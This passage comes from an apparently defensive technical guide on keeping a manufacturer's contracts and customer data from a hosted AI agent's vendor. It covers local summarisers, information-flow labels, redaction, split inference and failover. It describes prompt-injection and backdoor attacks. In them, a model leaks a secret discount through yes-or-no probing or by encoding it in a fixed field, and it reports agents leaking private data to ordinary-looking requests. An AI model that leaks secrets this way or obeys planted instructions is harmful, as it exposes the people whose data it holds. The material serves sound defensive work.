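| Free question, free-text answer | Any clause | Yes | Nothing |
| Free question, free text with prices filtered out | Anything that the filter misses, such as "a little under a fifth" | Yes | Some useful detail |
| Free question, yes-or-no answer | One bit per question | No | Explanations |
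| Fixed question, fixed fields | Only what fits in the fields | No | Answers to unusual questions |

A yes-or-no answer is much less safe if the agent can choose the question. It could ask whether the discount is above 50%, then, if not, whether it is above 25%, halving the range each time. Ten questions would identify the discount to a tenth of a percentage point. The tool server should therefore set the question as well as the answer format, and accept only a contract number from the agent.

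A model limited to fixed output fields can still leak a secret if hostile text or a backdoor controls it. It could report a deadline of 18 days to reveal a secret 18% discount, then leak something else on the next call. To limit the leak, the tool server could save the first answer for each contract and return it to every later caller, so repeated calls reveal nothing new.

The fields can also be wrong. Hidden text in a contract might get the model to report that there is no penalty, and a format check would accept that answer. The tool server could also ask the model for the clause number, then use ordinary software to confirm that the clause exists and contains the deadline. Neither the number nor the clause has to leave the premises. A clerk who needs an unusual question answered can open the contract directly. If the local model is down, the tool server should return an error, because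 sending the agent the contract instead would defeat the purpose of running the model locally.

### Research on splitting work between cloud and local models

Most research on cloud models that delegate to local ones has aimed to save money. Narayan, Biderman and colleagues at Stanford University published an early example, Minions, in February 2025. It answers questions about long financial, medical and scientific documents that only a local model reads.

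In the simpler version, the cloud model and the local model exchange messages until the cloud model can answer. This cut the cost of the cloud model by a factor of 30.4 but reached only 87% of the accuracy the cloud model achieved by reading the document itself. The local model performed poorly on long documents and on instructions with several steps. In the improved version, the cloud model writes a short program that splits the task into small jobs, each covering one piece of the document. The local model does the jobs in parallel, and the cloud model combines the results. Accuracy rose to 97.9% of what the cloud model achieved alone, while the cost saving fell to a factor of 5.7.

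In December 2025, He, Narayan and colleagues built on this work by studying small models that condense text for larger ones. In a system for writing research reports, local models with as few as three billion weights recovered 99% of the accuracy of a leading cloud model at 26% of the cost. Each token of condensed text from a model with seven billion weights carried 5.5 times as much information about the source as a token from a model in the same family with 1.5 billion.

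A higher figure is better for accuracy. But when the source is a confidential contract, the manufacturer wants to limit what the summary reveals about it, and a better summariser may leak more in the same number of words. The cost savings don't measure secrecy either, because a cloud model that reads one thirtieth as much text could still read the discount, which takes up only a few characters.

PAPILLON (Siyan et al., October 2024) did measure leakage, but in a system where a local model calls a cloud model. The local model rewrites the user's request without personal details and sends the result to the cloud model for help. The best version of the system kept answer quality high for 85.5% of requests, but 7.5% of the personal details still reached the cloud model. Nobody was attacking the system in that test, so the 7.5% figure suggests that a local model told to keep secrets will leak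 some by accident. It is not an upper limit on what the model would leak in response to a contract written to trick it.

Minions also gets good results because the cloud model can write whatever questions seem right for a document and the local model can reply in its own words, and the fixed format allows neither. The manufacturer could reasonably use Minions for public product manuals and keep the fixed questions for contracts.

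### Trusted hardware on the customer's devices

AgenTEE uses hardware to protect agents on phones and other small devices, much as Omega does for agents in the cloud. Abdollahi and colleagues put the agent's program, the model and each outside application into separate confidential virtual machines. Each component's owner checks a signed report of the software running in its virtual machine before sending it any weights or private instructions. The components then check one another and exchange messages through protected memory.

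The protection would slow queries only slightly. With a small Llama model, a typical chatbot query took 289.6 seconds in AgenTEE, 4.2% longer than the 277.8 seconds it took with ordinary programs on the same device. The increase was less than 5.15% in every test. But these queries took almost five minutes each because Abdollahi and colleagues used an inexpensive development board without a protected graphics processor. They also ran a prototype version of the Arm technology that AgenTEE needs, because it wasn't yet available in commercial hardware. Each result is the median of only nine queries.

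AgenTEE mainly protects the companies that supply the model and the agent. It assumes that users trust their own devices, and requests pass through an ordinary application before they reach the protected part. If a workstation's operating system is compromised, malware could therefore copy a contract before it gets there. AgenTEE's threat model also excludes side channels and physical attacks, although people lose laptops and phones far more often than servers.

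The manufacturer already has a more practical option for its machine room, which is to run the model in a confidential virtual machine on Azure Local. In November, Microsoft made these virtual machines generally available on supported AMD processors and released a preview for Intel processors. A confidential virtual machine could hide the model's memory from malware on the host or from an administrator who manages the server but has no right to read contracts. If the model uses a graphics processor, that processor needs its own protection.

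A signed report could also show the tool server that it is sending contracts to the approved model and not to a replacement. But the report would be equally valid for a model that already had a backdoor when the manufacturer approved it. None of this hardware would affect the contract summary either, because it has to leave the protected machine before anyone can use it.

A recent test of cloud providers gives another reason for caution. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how the security researcher HD Moore sent AI providers prompts containing fake secrets and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many providers, then disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which runs models only on trusted hardware. The sample is very small, and Miller doesn't establish that the hardware failed. The manufacturer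 could run the same test in-house by having the summariser read a dummy contract that contains a fake password, then watching for anyone who tries to use the password.

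## Separating traffic by sensitivity

The manufacturer's summariser keeps contracts on the premises only if the agent has no other route to them. If someone attached a contract to a support ticket, the agent could read it through the ticketing system, and the full text would reach the vendor. To prevent this, the manufacturer has to decide where each kind of data may go and enforce that decision on every route.

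### Network, tunnel and information

Companies can separate traffic in three ways, and people often credit one of them with protection that only another provides.

| Separation | What it controls | Example at the manufacturer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| By network | Which machines can connect to each other | The parts-catalogue server can't connect to the customer database | An agent that can call both can carry data between them |
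| By tunnel | Which credentials and routes a call uses | The keys for tunnel A don't work on tunnel B | Both tunnels deliver their results to the same agent |
| By information | Which data may enter a context, and where it may go next | A session that has read order rows can't email a stranger | Wrong labels, and hints in the agent's choice of actions |

Suppose tunnel A connects the agent to a ticketing system and tunnel B connects it to an order database. The tunnels run on different machines with different keys, and nobody breaks into either. When a clerk asks the agent to answer a ticket, the harness puts the ticket and the order rows into one context. The agent sends its reply through tunnel A, and that reply can contain anything in the context. Customer data can therefore pass from the database to the ticketing system through the vendor, even though the two systems never connect directly.

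The risk grows with each tunnel connected to the same context. Data from each tunnel can leave through any of the others, so n tunnels create n(n − 1) paths. Two tunnels create 2 paths, and five create 20.

The second tunnel is still useful because a thief who steals the keys to tunnel A doesn't receive any order lookups, and the manufacturer can shut down tunnel B without stopping the support desk. But to keep the data apart, the manufacturer needs either a separate agent for each tunnel, with no shared memory or files, or a rule that still applies to the data once it enters the agent's context.

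### Network zones and factory equipment

A network zone is a group of machines behind a firewall that allows only listed connections to other zones. The manufacturer might have separate zones for the office, customer data, the contract archive with its local model, engineers' workstations, and the factory. A hostile command on the engineer's workstation could then reach the test equipment but not the contracts.

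Zones also enforce routing decisions that would otherwise be only defaults. NVIDIA's *Which Agent Stack Routes OpenClaw Inference to a Local vLLM Server* explains that keeping an agent's model calls on the premises requires both a local model and a network rule that blocks outside hosts. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's open-source software for running always-on assistants, provides both. The manufacturer can apply such a rule to the machine that runs the summariser, but not to the tunnel client, which has to reach the vendor.

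Official guidance warns against relying on zones alone. *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises companies not to trust a machine or user because of its place on the network, and to decide on access to each resource session by session. A call that arrives through tunnel B would therefore still need proof of whose authority it was made under. These checks control who may fetch an order, but they don't apply to the order once it is in the agent's context. CISA's *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023) comes closer to covering that gap, because it treats data as a separate pillar and includes categorising and labelling it.

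Industrial control systems need stricter separation because a wrong command can damage equipment or injure someone. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) recommends a buffer network between office and control systems, so that traffic doesn't pass directly between them. It also describes one-way gateways, which use hardware to let data leave the control network but not enter it.

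A tunnel can't work across a one-way gateway, because the agent's calls arrive as replies to the tunnel client. An administrator who sets up a tunnel in the factory, believing it safe because it is "outbound-only", would let in the inbound traffic that the gateway is meant to block.

The manufacturer could instead copy pressure readings from its factory through a one-way gateway to a database in the office zone and let the agent query the copy. The agent could then diagnose a fault but not change a pump's speed. An engineer would have to make that change from inside the factory network. This arrangement protects the equipment, but the readings might still be confidential, so the manufacturer would also have to decide who may see them.

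### Labels and the strictest-label rule

A sensitivity label states where data may go. In the simplest scheme, the labels form an ordered set, such as public < internal < customer < contract. Each destination has a clearance, which is the strictest label it may receive. A context that has read items with labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ takes the strictest of them:

label(context) = max(ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ)

The agent may send data from the context to a destination only if label(context) ≤ clearance(destination).

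The vendor is a destination too, since every tool result goes into a context on its servers. Suppose the manufacturer clears the vendor for customer data, the local model for contracts, and the email address on a public ticket for public data only. A session that starts with a public label might then go as follows:

| Step | Label of the data | Session's label afterwards | Gateway's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
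| Read the ticket | Public | Public | Allow |
| Search the parts catalogue | Public | Public | Allow |
| Look up the sender's orders | Customer | Customer | Allow, because the vendor has clearance for customer data |
| Fetch the full contract | Contract | Customer | Refuse, because the vendor lacks clearance for contracts |
| Email a reply to the address on the ticket | Customer | Customer | Refuse, because that address has clearance for public data only |

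The last refusal would block the leak to the outsider, but also a legitimate reply to a customer about their own order. A single scale can't separate the two cases because every customer's orders have the same label.

Labels that list authorised readers can. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use such labels in FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft. When an agent combines two items, only people who may read both may read the result:

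R(combined) = R(first) ∩ R(second)

The agent may send the result only if every recipient is authorised to read everything in its context. At the manufacturer, support staff may read both customers' orders, but customers A and B may each read only their own. If the context contains both sets of orders, only support staff may receive the result, so the gateway would refuse to email it to either customer. This blocks the competitor leak even if the hostile ticket fools the model, but the manufacturer must verify who filed the ticket.

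Reader sets form a lattice, which means some labels can't be ranked against each other, but any two have a least strict label that covers both. For example, the labels on A's orders and B's orders can't be ranked, but the label "support staff only" covers both.

FIDES also labels data by integrity, meaning whether an outsider could have written it. Once an agent reads anything untrusted, its context becomes untrusted, and a policy can then forbid consequential actions. Under such a policy, the agent could not cancel an order on its own after reading the ticket in the table.

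The manufacturer could enforce labels at its gateway, because tool results pass through it on their way to the vendor. The gateway would have to identify which calls belong to the same session and keep one record of that session across both tunnels. If tunnel A had a separate gateway with no record of tunnel B's results, that gateway would treat the session as public and let the reply out. Calls to tools that the vendor runs itself don't pass through the manufacturer's gateway at all. An agent with order rows in its context could put them into a web request from its cloud sandbox, so the manufacturer would have to turn off or restrict the sandbox's web access in the vendor's settings.

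The timing of the check also matters. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, give the example of a function that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. A gateway that looks only at the session's current label would allow the call and detect the problem after the email had been sent. APPA works out the label the session would have after the call and checks the recipients against it before allowing the call. It then checks the actual result before adding it to the context, in case it differs from what the tool's description declared.

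### Releasing an approved summary

*SPA* (2026), another system for agents, gives a model's output the combined labels of everything that went into it, so an agent can't remove a secret's label by having a model rewrite it. Under this rule, even the three-field summary from the manufacturer's local model keeps the label "contract", so the gateway won't pass it to the vendor.

To use the summary, the manufacturer has to lower its label deliberately, which is called declassification. A clerk who wants to know whether customer A can claim compensation might trigger the following steps:

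1. The clerk starts a new session and types the contract number. No ticket text enters the context, so the context stays trusted.
2. The agent sends the number through tunnel B. The tool server gives the contract to the local model, which has clearance for it.
3. The local model fills in the fields: delivery within 45 days, penalty yes, notice period 60 days. The answer still has the label "contract".
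4. The gateway applies a release rule that the manufacturer's lawyers approved in advance. The rule requires exactly these fields, permitted values in each, and a request from a trusted context. If all three conditions hold, the gateway changes the label to "customer", with support staff and customer A as readers.
5. The gateway records the release and passes the fields to the vendor.
6. The clerk asks the agent to write to the customer. The gateway allows the email because the recipient's address is the one on customer A's record.

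The 18% discount never receives the lower label, because the release rule has no field for it.

The condition about trusted context keeps outsiders from choosing what the company releases, a property Costa and colleagues call robust declassification. Without that condition, a hostile ticket could make the agent request a summary of every contract, and each release would satisfy the rule. FIDES can also record in the label how much an answer can convey. Yes-or-no answers rank lowest, followed by choices from a list and then free text, so a policy can release the first two types and hold back free text.

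A person could also approve each release separately. In APPA, an approval covers one exact call and leaves the session's label unchanged, so the next message needs its own approval. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) considered letting their agent ask a person to declassify data for the rest of a session, but decided against it because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. The manufacturer could reasonably use the lawyers' rule for the question clerks ask every day and individual approval for anything unusual.

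In a Microsoft demonstration, an agent hosted in Azure reasons about a user's symptoms and calls a tool server on the user's own machine when it needs medical history. The local side is supposed to share only the minimum. For laboratory reports, the local model produces a structured summary and sends only that to the cloud. But a list of abnormal blood results is still medical data, even without a name and address. Under a label scheme, someone would have to approve sending it to the cloud.

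### How well labelled agents work

FIDES tries to keep the agent's context from taking on stricter labels. When a tool returns data that would raise the context's label, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool or, as in CaMeL, have a quarantined model extract something from it. It can also read the data directly, but the context then takes on the stricter label.

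Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks. Hostile instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks turned off. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent. FIDES's extra machinery therefore matters mainly for getting work done under the checks, as the completion rates without an attack show:

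| Agent, using GPT-4o | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

On average across the four settings, the checks cut the ordinary agent's completion rate from about 84% to 42%, and FIDES recovered 8 of the lost percentage points. With the stronger model o1, FIDES led the ordinary agent by 16 points. GPT-4o and o1 are old models, so the checks would probably reduce a current model's completion rate less.

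These results are more informative about prompt injection than about protecting secrets. In the tests, FIDES created variables only when data was untrusted, never because it was confidential. Costa and colleagues also assume that no adversary sees what is sent to the planning model. If FIDES ran entirely on the vendor's servers, a manufacturer's contracts would have to leave its premises before FIDES could store them in variables. A manufacturer that wants to hide contracts from its vendor would therefore have to keep the variables, and run the model that reads them, on its own side of the tunnel.

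FIDES stops data from flowing directly into a forbidden call, but an observer can still learn something from which calls the agent makes. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such systems, concludes that harm can come from how data influences an action as well as from the content the agent sends. Costa and colleagues leave these indirect flows open because preventing them would rule out almost any public action once the agent has read secret data.

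Later systems mostly try to reduce the number of failed tasks and approval requests that the checks cause. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, an agent that runs on top of FIDES and considers the labels when planning, so that it can avoid steps the policy would block. They argue that completion rates alone are misleading, because an unprotected agent in real use would stop to ask a person before each consequential action. With o3-mini and no human approvals, the unprotected agent completed 24.3% of tasks, FIDES 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES across the benchmark (19.2 against 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

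When APPA blocks a call, it lists what would make the call permissible, such as approval of that one call. It can also read risky material in a disposable branch of the session, which returns only a value from a fixed list. Across 6,600 test runs, it completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in the 1,320 runs where Kravchenko and colleagues tested its defences. APPA's checks can run at a gateway, but branching a session presumably needs control of the harness, which the customer of a hosted agent doesn't have.

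*Sightline* (2026) addresses label creep, in which a call inherits labels from inputs that had no effect on it. For example, once a clerk's session has read a contract summary, even a question about office hours would carry a customer label. Sightline estimates which inputs flowed into a call and drops the labels of the rest. It removed significantly more label creep than six of seven alternatives, and a policy that used its output blocked all 34 attack calls. However, Sightline kept the labels for almost all attack-related flows rather than all of them, and a missed label on a contract would be a leak.

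Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, provide the best evidence for taking the decision away from the agent's model. They tested agents that had been told to check for consent before sharing private data, and obtained 43.8% to 75.6% of the protected items without any prompt injection. The requests looked like ordinary joint work, so the agents often didn't recognise that they were disclosing anything. Some agents leaked information through what they declined to do rather than what they wrote.

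Their defence, FlowSeal, labels each record's owner based on where the data came from and checks every write or share outside the agent's conversation. With FlowSeal, leakage was 0% to 3.3% and agents completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. In a test with live Gmail and Notion accounts, leakage in one type of attack fell from 34.7% to zero. FlowSeal still uses a model to judge whether a proposed message reveals a protected record, but that model sees only the records and the message, so the requester can't argue with it. Shim and colleagues did not test prompt injection, which the support desk would also have to withstand.

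### Rules by source and automatic classification

The simplest way to assign labels is with a fixed rule for each source. For example, everything from the contract archive gets "contract", and everything from the customer database gets "customer". Nothing written in a document can change its label, and an auditor can read the whole policy on one page.

Fixed rules miss data that has moved. If a salesperson pastes a discount clause into a ticket, the clause gets the ticket's label. The rules can also be too strict, for example when they restrict a public brochure because it is stored in a confidential archive. New sources have no label until someone assigns one. APPA marks their data as "unknown" and blocks any call that depends on the missing label unless an approved procedure can supply it.

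A classifier reads the content instead, so it could catch the pasted clause, but it also makes mistakes, and small error rates add up over many requests. Suppose the manufacturer's agent handles 10,000 requests a day, 300 of them sensitive, and a classifier decides which must stay on the premises. Suppose also that it catches 98% of the sensitive requests and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Kept on the premises | Sent to the vendor | Total |
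|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 294 | 6 | 300 |
| Not sensitive | 485 | 9,215 | 9,700 |
| Total | 779 | 9,221 | 10,000 |

The classifier misroutes six sensitive requests a day, or about 1,500 over a year of 250 working days. It also holds back 485 harmless ones, so only 294 (38%) of the 779 requests it holds back are sensitive. Staff who see mostly false alarms may start overriding them. Making the classifier less strict would reduce the false alarms but let more contracts through.

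Long tasks raise the risk further. If the classifier misses 2% of sensitive requests and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one in a task with ten is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. In practice the errors cluster, as they do with repeated injection attempts. An attacker can also look for wording that the classifier misses.

The manufacturer would do better to apply fixed rules first and use the classifier only on sources with mixed content. Suppose the rules cover 280 of the 300 sensitive requests, and the other 20 are among 2,000 requests that involve ticket attachments and free text. With the same error rates, the classifier would miss 0.4 sensitive requests a day, or two in a working week, and raise 99 false alarms a day.

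Not all products that divide work between local and cloud models do so by sensitivity. *Bringing local models and sandboxed tools to Windows and GitHub Copilot* (Nikoletich and Schaefer, 2026) announced that GitHub's coding assistant would choose between local and cloud models automatically, and described the choice in terms of speed, performance and cost. Such a router might send a secret to the cloud because the task is hard. Perplexity's agent is designed for confidentiality, and can start a task in the cloud and hand the confidential parts to a model on the user's Mac without restarting, according to *Your files stay put* (Nuñez, 2026). The cloud agent has to recognise a confidential part before reading it, so a rule based on the file's location would be safer than one based on its contents.

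Microsoft's *Building a Privacy-Aware Personal Agent with Microsoft Foundry Local*, from November 2026, describes a more cautious router. Yixuan Li, a master's student at Imperial College London, built an agent that plans on the user's device and asks a cloud model only to improve selected subtasks. For each one, the agent does the following:

1. It replaces sensitive values in the instruction and the local result with placeholders such as "PERSON_1". The list that links placeholders to real values stays on the device.
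2. It applies fixed checks. A redaction error, a critical secret, an unavailable cloud service or a spent budget keeps the subtask local.
3. It scores whether cloud help is worthwhile, based on the local model's confidence and features of the task, and asks for help if the score reaches a threshold of 0.5.
4. It sends the cloud model a package that has no field for the original data.
5. It checks the answer for leaked values, invented placeholders and lost citations, and falls back to the local result if a check fails.

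The score can't override the fixed checks. Li notes that it isn't a calibrated probability, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean a 50% chance. The project's 405 runs used synthetic data and included tasks such as finding the current commercial terms among conflicting documents. Li reports that selective cloud help improved the quality of the work while the raw sensitive evidence stayed on the device.

A benchmark of that size can't rule out rare leaks. With no leaks in 405 independent runs, the true leak rate could still be about 0.7%, or about two leaks a day among the manufacturer's 300 sensitive requests. Li's planner also runs locally, so it can read everything before selecting what to send. A hosted agent plans on the vendor's servers, so the manufacturer's gateway would have to make the same selection with less information about the task.

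### Redaction

The manufacturer could use placeholders with its hosted agent too. The gateway would replace each customer's name and email address before returning order rows. Each customer would always get the same placeholder, so the agent could still work out that CUSTOMER_7 has two late orders.

The gateway has to redact every tool result, not just the employee's prompt. For *The Agent Needs Identity. The Model Does Not*, Figuera (2026) built a small support agent with invented customer records. Figuera points out that a tool may restore a real email address to perform a lookup, then return the whole customer record, including the address, to the model. Streamed answers and logs can also leak the address.

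The gateway should also check that the recipient may read a real value before restoring it. Suppose a hostile ticket gets the agent to write "CUSTOMER_7's address is EMAIL_7" in a reply to an outsider. If the gateway automatically fills in placeholders in outgoing messages, it will leak the address, even though the vendor never saw it.

Redaction works best on data with a recognisable form, such as email addresses and account numbers. It can miss a nickname or a misspelled company name. The local model in the PAPILLON experiments also let some personal details through. Other details can identify a customer even when the name is removed. For example, the manufacturer may have only one customer that ordered 40 seals for a desalination plant in Malta.

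Some secrets, such as the 18% discount, are not identifiers. Replacing the discount with a placeholder would hide it, but the agent could not then answer a question about price. In a label scheme, redaction is another form of release because it produces a less sensitive copy, and someone has to decide how much lower the copy's label may be. APPA accepts such a copy only from an approved redaction program, and limits which labels that program's input and output may have.

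### Split inference

Split inference divides a language model between two machines. The model converts text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. The customer's computer converts the text and runs the first and last few layers. A cloud server runs the layers in between, so it receives intermediate numbers but no text.

In *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Cunningham (2026) built a split inference system and tested how well an attacker on the cloud server could recover the input. The attacker was a small neural network trained on about 880 examples to guess each token from the numbers representing it.

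| Layers on the customer's side before the split | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|
| 2 | 58.8% |
| 4 | 44.3% |
| 6 | 44.8% |
| 8 | 34.8% |

Results varied by about 10% between runs because the test set had only 221 samples. Cunningham regards the figures as a minimum because the attacker guessed each token separately, without using the surrounding words. An attacker who recovers a third of a contract's tokens and knows how contracts usually read could probably fill in much of the rest.

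The protection also depends on the cloud not having the weights of the customer's layers. A published algorithm can use the full weights to reconstruct the exact input from the intermediate numbers. Anyone can download the weights of a public model, so the customer would need to retrain its layers privately. Cunningham suggests this retraining but has not tested it.

Splitting a model also slows it down. Over an internet connection with a delay of about 80 milliseconds, a split model with seven billion weights produced around nine tokens a second, compared with about 39 when the same graphics card ran the whole model locally. Splitting therefore makes sense only for models too large for the customer's machine, because a customer who can run the whole model locally would get faster answers and reveal nothing.

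Split inference wouldn't hide contracts from the vendor of a hosted agent. The vendor would have to give the manufacturer the outer layers of its model, and would keep a copy of their weights. Retraining those layers privately might help, but the vendor would have to allow it. Split inference better suits a company that runs an open model on rented graphics processors and wants to hide its text from their owner.

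## Failover between tunnels, and shutting one off

The manufacturer's labels and release rules protect a contract only while requests take a route that enforces them. Machines crash and carriers have outages, so companies often add a second route and let software switch to it, which engineers call failover. The second route may have weaker checks. Failover can also keep traffic flowing after someone closes a tunnel on purpose, because the software may treat the closure as a fault and switch routes.

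### Four kinds of backup

A replica is another copy of the tunnel client that runs on a different machine but serves the same tunnel with the same credentials. For Anthropic's tunnels, Cloudflare's network sends each request to the geographically closest replica. If that connection fails, it retries with the others in no guaranteed order. A Cloudflare tunnel can have up to 25 replicas, according to Cloudflare's *Configuration*.

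OpenAI's relay doesn't need to choose a client for each call, because each client requests calls when it has room. If a client crashes, it stops requesting calls and the others collect the next ones. But OpenAI's client keeps the calls it has collected in memory, so a crash loses them, and the agent eventually gets a timeout.

Neither method necessarily tests the tools behind the tunnel. If one of two OpenAI clients loses its connection to the order server, it can keep collecting lookup requests and returning errors. It may even collect more than half of the requests, because returning an error takes less time than completing a lookup.

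A second tunnel from the same vendor has its own credentials and routes, so it can keep working after a mistake or theft that affects the first. Cloudflare sells a load balancer that steers traffic away from unhealthy tunnels, but it is meant for companies that run their own Cloudflare tunnels. Anthropic allows ten tunnels per organisation, each with a separate domain. Its documentation describes no automatic switch between them, so an administrator would have to give the agent the second address. If the agent already has both addresses and its tool list includes an order lookup from each tunnel, the model may switch by itself when one lookup returns an error.

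Anthropic's customers can't choose a carrier other than Cloudflare for a tunnel, so they would need another kind of connection to protect against a Cloudflare outage. They could use a public endpoint that accepts only Anthropic's addresses, or a worker that can reach the tool server.

The last kind of backup replaces a local model with a cloud one and, unlike the other backups, changes who reads the data. The tool server or router usually detects a timeout or error and sends the same prompt to the cloud.

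| Backup | What triggers the switch | Who or what chooses the new path | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replica | A failed connection, or a client that stops asking for work | Cloudflare's network, or whichever OpenAI client asks next | A revoked credential or a vendor outage stops every replica |
| Second tunnel | A failed health check, or a person who notices | A load balancer, an administrator or the agent's model | An outage at the carrier stops both tunnels |
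| Different carrier | The customer's own monitoring | An administrator | An outage at the vendor or the customer's site stops both paths |
| Cloud model | A timeout or an error from the local model | The tool server or router | The contract leaves the premises |

### Two paths that fail together

Suppose each of two paths works 99.5% of the time, which means about 44 hours of downtime a year. If they fail independently, at least one of them works for this share of the time:

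1 − (1 − 0.995)² = 0.999975, or 99.9975%

That leaves about 13 minutes a year with no working path. Now suppose that something both paths need, such as the carrier or the building's internet line, fails 0.1% of the time:

0.999 × 0.999975 = 0.998975, or about 99.9%

Downtime rises from 13 minutes to about nine hours a year. Adding a third path that shares the same weakness would save only 13 minutes of that, while halving the shared failure would save more than four hours.

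The calculation also assumes that switching is instant. If the main path fails 20 times a year and an administrator takes 15 minutes to switch each time, switching adds five hours of downtime a year.

Replicas share a carrier, and they can also use the same token and certificates. Anthropic's *Deploy MCP tunnels with Docker Compose* therefore tells customers to add a host by copying the whole installation folder. All copies of the proxy's certificate expire at the same time, 90 days after the setup program created the original, and renewing the certificate on one host doesn't update the copies on the others.

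An outage of Cloudflare's tunnel service on 28 July 2026 shows how large a shared failure can be. According to btw.media, several customers reported degraded or unavailable tunnels. Cloudflare opened the incident at 17:56 UTC, had a fix in place by 18:52 and declared it resolved at 20:44. A customer without service for the full 2 hours and 48 minutes would have had almost 13 times the yearly downtime that the first formula predicts.

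Cloudflare didn't publish a cause or the number of customers affected, and btw.media doesn't report whether any of Anthropic's tunnels failed. Cloudflare told customers who still had problems to restart their connectors. A company that follows this advice should restart one replica at a time and check that it works before restarting the next.

Replicas would not have helped much on 5 May either. Cloudflare (2026) reported that restarts of its internal services disconnected active tunnels, which then all tried to reconnect at once. The surge caused errors and failed registrations. Each extra replica adds four connections to such a surge.

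Failover can also miss a fault. For two weeks in May, some tunnel connections through Cloudflare's data centre in Anchorage failed or timed out. Cloudflare (2026) explained that its path-selection software had rated the bad route as working, so automatic failover did not start immediately.

The manufacturer can catch such faults with a test that covers the whole route. For an Anthropic tunnel, the test has to start from Claude. An agent could look up a made-up order every ten minutes, and the manufacturer's monitoring could raise an alarm if the correct answer doesn't come back.

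### When the backup has weaker protections

The easiest backup for tunnel B is tunnel A, which the manufacturer already runs. An administrator could add a route from tunnel A to the customer database in a few minutes. The support desk would then keep working if tunnel B failed, but everyone allowed to attach tunnel A to an agent could reach customer data. A thief with tunnel A's credentials could also intercept order lookups.

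A separate backup can also be weaker, particularly if someone copied its settings months ago. The manufacturer has since cut tunnel B's functions from 12 to two and moved its logs to a central store.

| Protection | Main path | Backup | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 2, each limited to one customer per call | 12, most of them able to list every customer | The agent can copy the customer database in a few calls |
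| Cap on order lookups | 50 an hour | 50 an hour, counted separately | An attacker who uses both paths can copy 3,000 customers' orders in 30 hours instead of 60 |
| Session's label | "Customer", because the session has read order rows | No record of the session | The gateway may let the agent email those rows to a stranger |
| Logs | Sent to a central store | Kept on the backup machine | Investigators may miss the calls |
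| Clearance for contracts | Yes, for the local model | No, for the cloud model | The vendor receives the contract |

Staff may not notice any of this, because the agent keeps answering their questions.

Both gateways should share one counter for the cap and one record of session labels. If a gateway can't find a session's record, it should assume the strictest label. A gateway also needs a reliable way to tell which calls belong to the same session. Some gateways may have used the Model Context Protocol's session header for this, but the July revision removed it (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026).

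OpenAI's client offers a partial check for outdated settings. Since version 0.0.14, each replica logs a digest of the web interfaces that Harpoon, the client's built-in tool server, could reach at startup. An administrator can compare the digests without exposing addresses or secrets. OpenAI warns that matching digests don't prove that the replicas are healthy or that their settings still match after later changes.

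The manufacturer should also test whether the backup blocks forbidden requests. Once a week, it could send a request for all customers' orders through the backup and raise an alarm if the request succeeds.

### Fail open and fail closed

A system fails open if it lets requests through when a protection is unavailable, and fails closed if it refuses them. In *Privacy-Routed LLM Inference*, Guatu describes discovering that a system had accidentally failed open. When Guatu's local model briefly timed out, a fallback rule sent a summary of private data to a cloud model to keep the service running. Guatu concluded that "unavailability is better than exposure".

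Guatu's remedy was to route requests by the source of the data, with no cloud fallback for anything sensitive. The simplified script in the article, however, keeps a request local only if the text contains the flag "--private" and sends everything else to the cloud, so forgetting the flag exposes sensitive data.

In the routing example, the manufacturer sends 294 sensitive requests a day to its local model. If that model is down 0.5% of the time and the router fails open, the cloud receives this many of them:

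294 × 0.005 = 1.47 a day

Over 250 working days, that comes to about 370 requests, in addition to the six a day that the classifier already misses. The 370 would not be spread evenly over the year. Half a percent of 250 days is a day and a quarter, so one long failure could send a whole day's sensitive requests to the cloud.

An attacker could also cause the failure. A hostile command on the engineer's workstation might flood the model server with requests until contract summaries time out. This would help an attacker who can read the vendor's transcripts but can't get into the contract archive.

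If the manufacturer fails closed with one local server, it refuses about 370 requests a year. Adding a second server that is equally reliable and fails independently would cut that to about two, without sending any contracts to the cloud. The second server would need the same login requirement and network limits as the first.

Refusing everything would be excessive, because some requests don't depend on the missing protection.

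| What is unavailable | Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model | Summarise a contract | Refuse | The vendor has no clearance for contracts |
| Gateway | Look up an order | Refuse | Nothing else enforces the hourly cap |
| Central log store | Cancel an order | Refuse | The company would lose the record of who asked |
| Central log store | Search the public parts catalogue | Allow | The search reveals nothing confidential and changes nothing |
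| Person who approves replies | Send a reply that the agent worded freely | Hold | The text could contain another customer's data |

Failing closed lets an attacker stop the support desk by crashing the gateway. It can also lead employees to find their own workarounds. If the summariser is down all afternoon, a clerk may paste a contract into the agent's chat window to finish a task. The manufacturer should therefore make it easy for clerks to open contracts directly during an outage. Failing closed also has to block every route the agent could use to fetch the contract.

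### Actions that happen twice

Switching paths in the middle of a call can make the agent repeat an action. Suppose it orders a replacement seal kit for a customer:

1. The agent calls the ordering function.
2. The tool server creates order 7731.
3. The connection breaks before the reply reaches the vendor.
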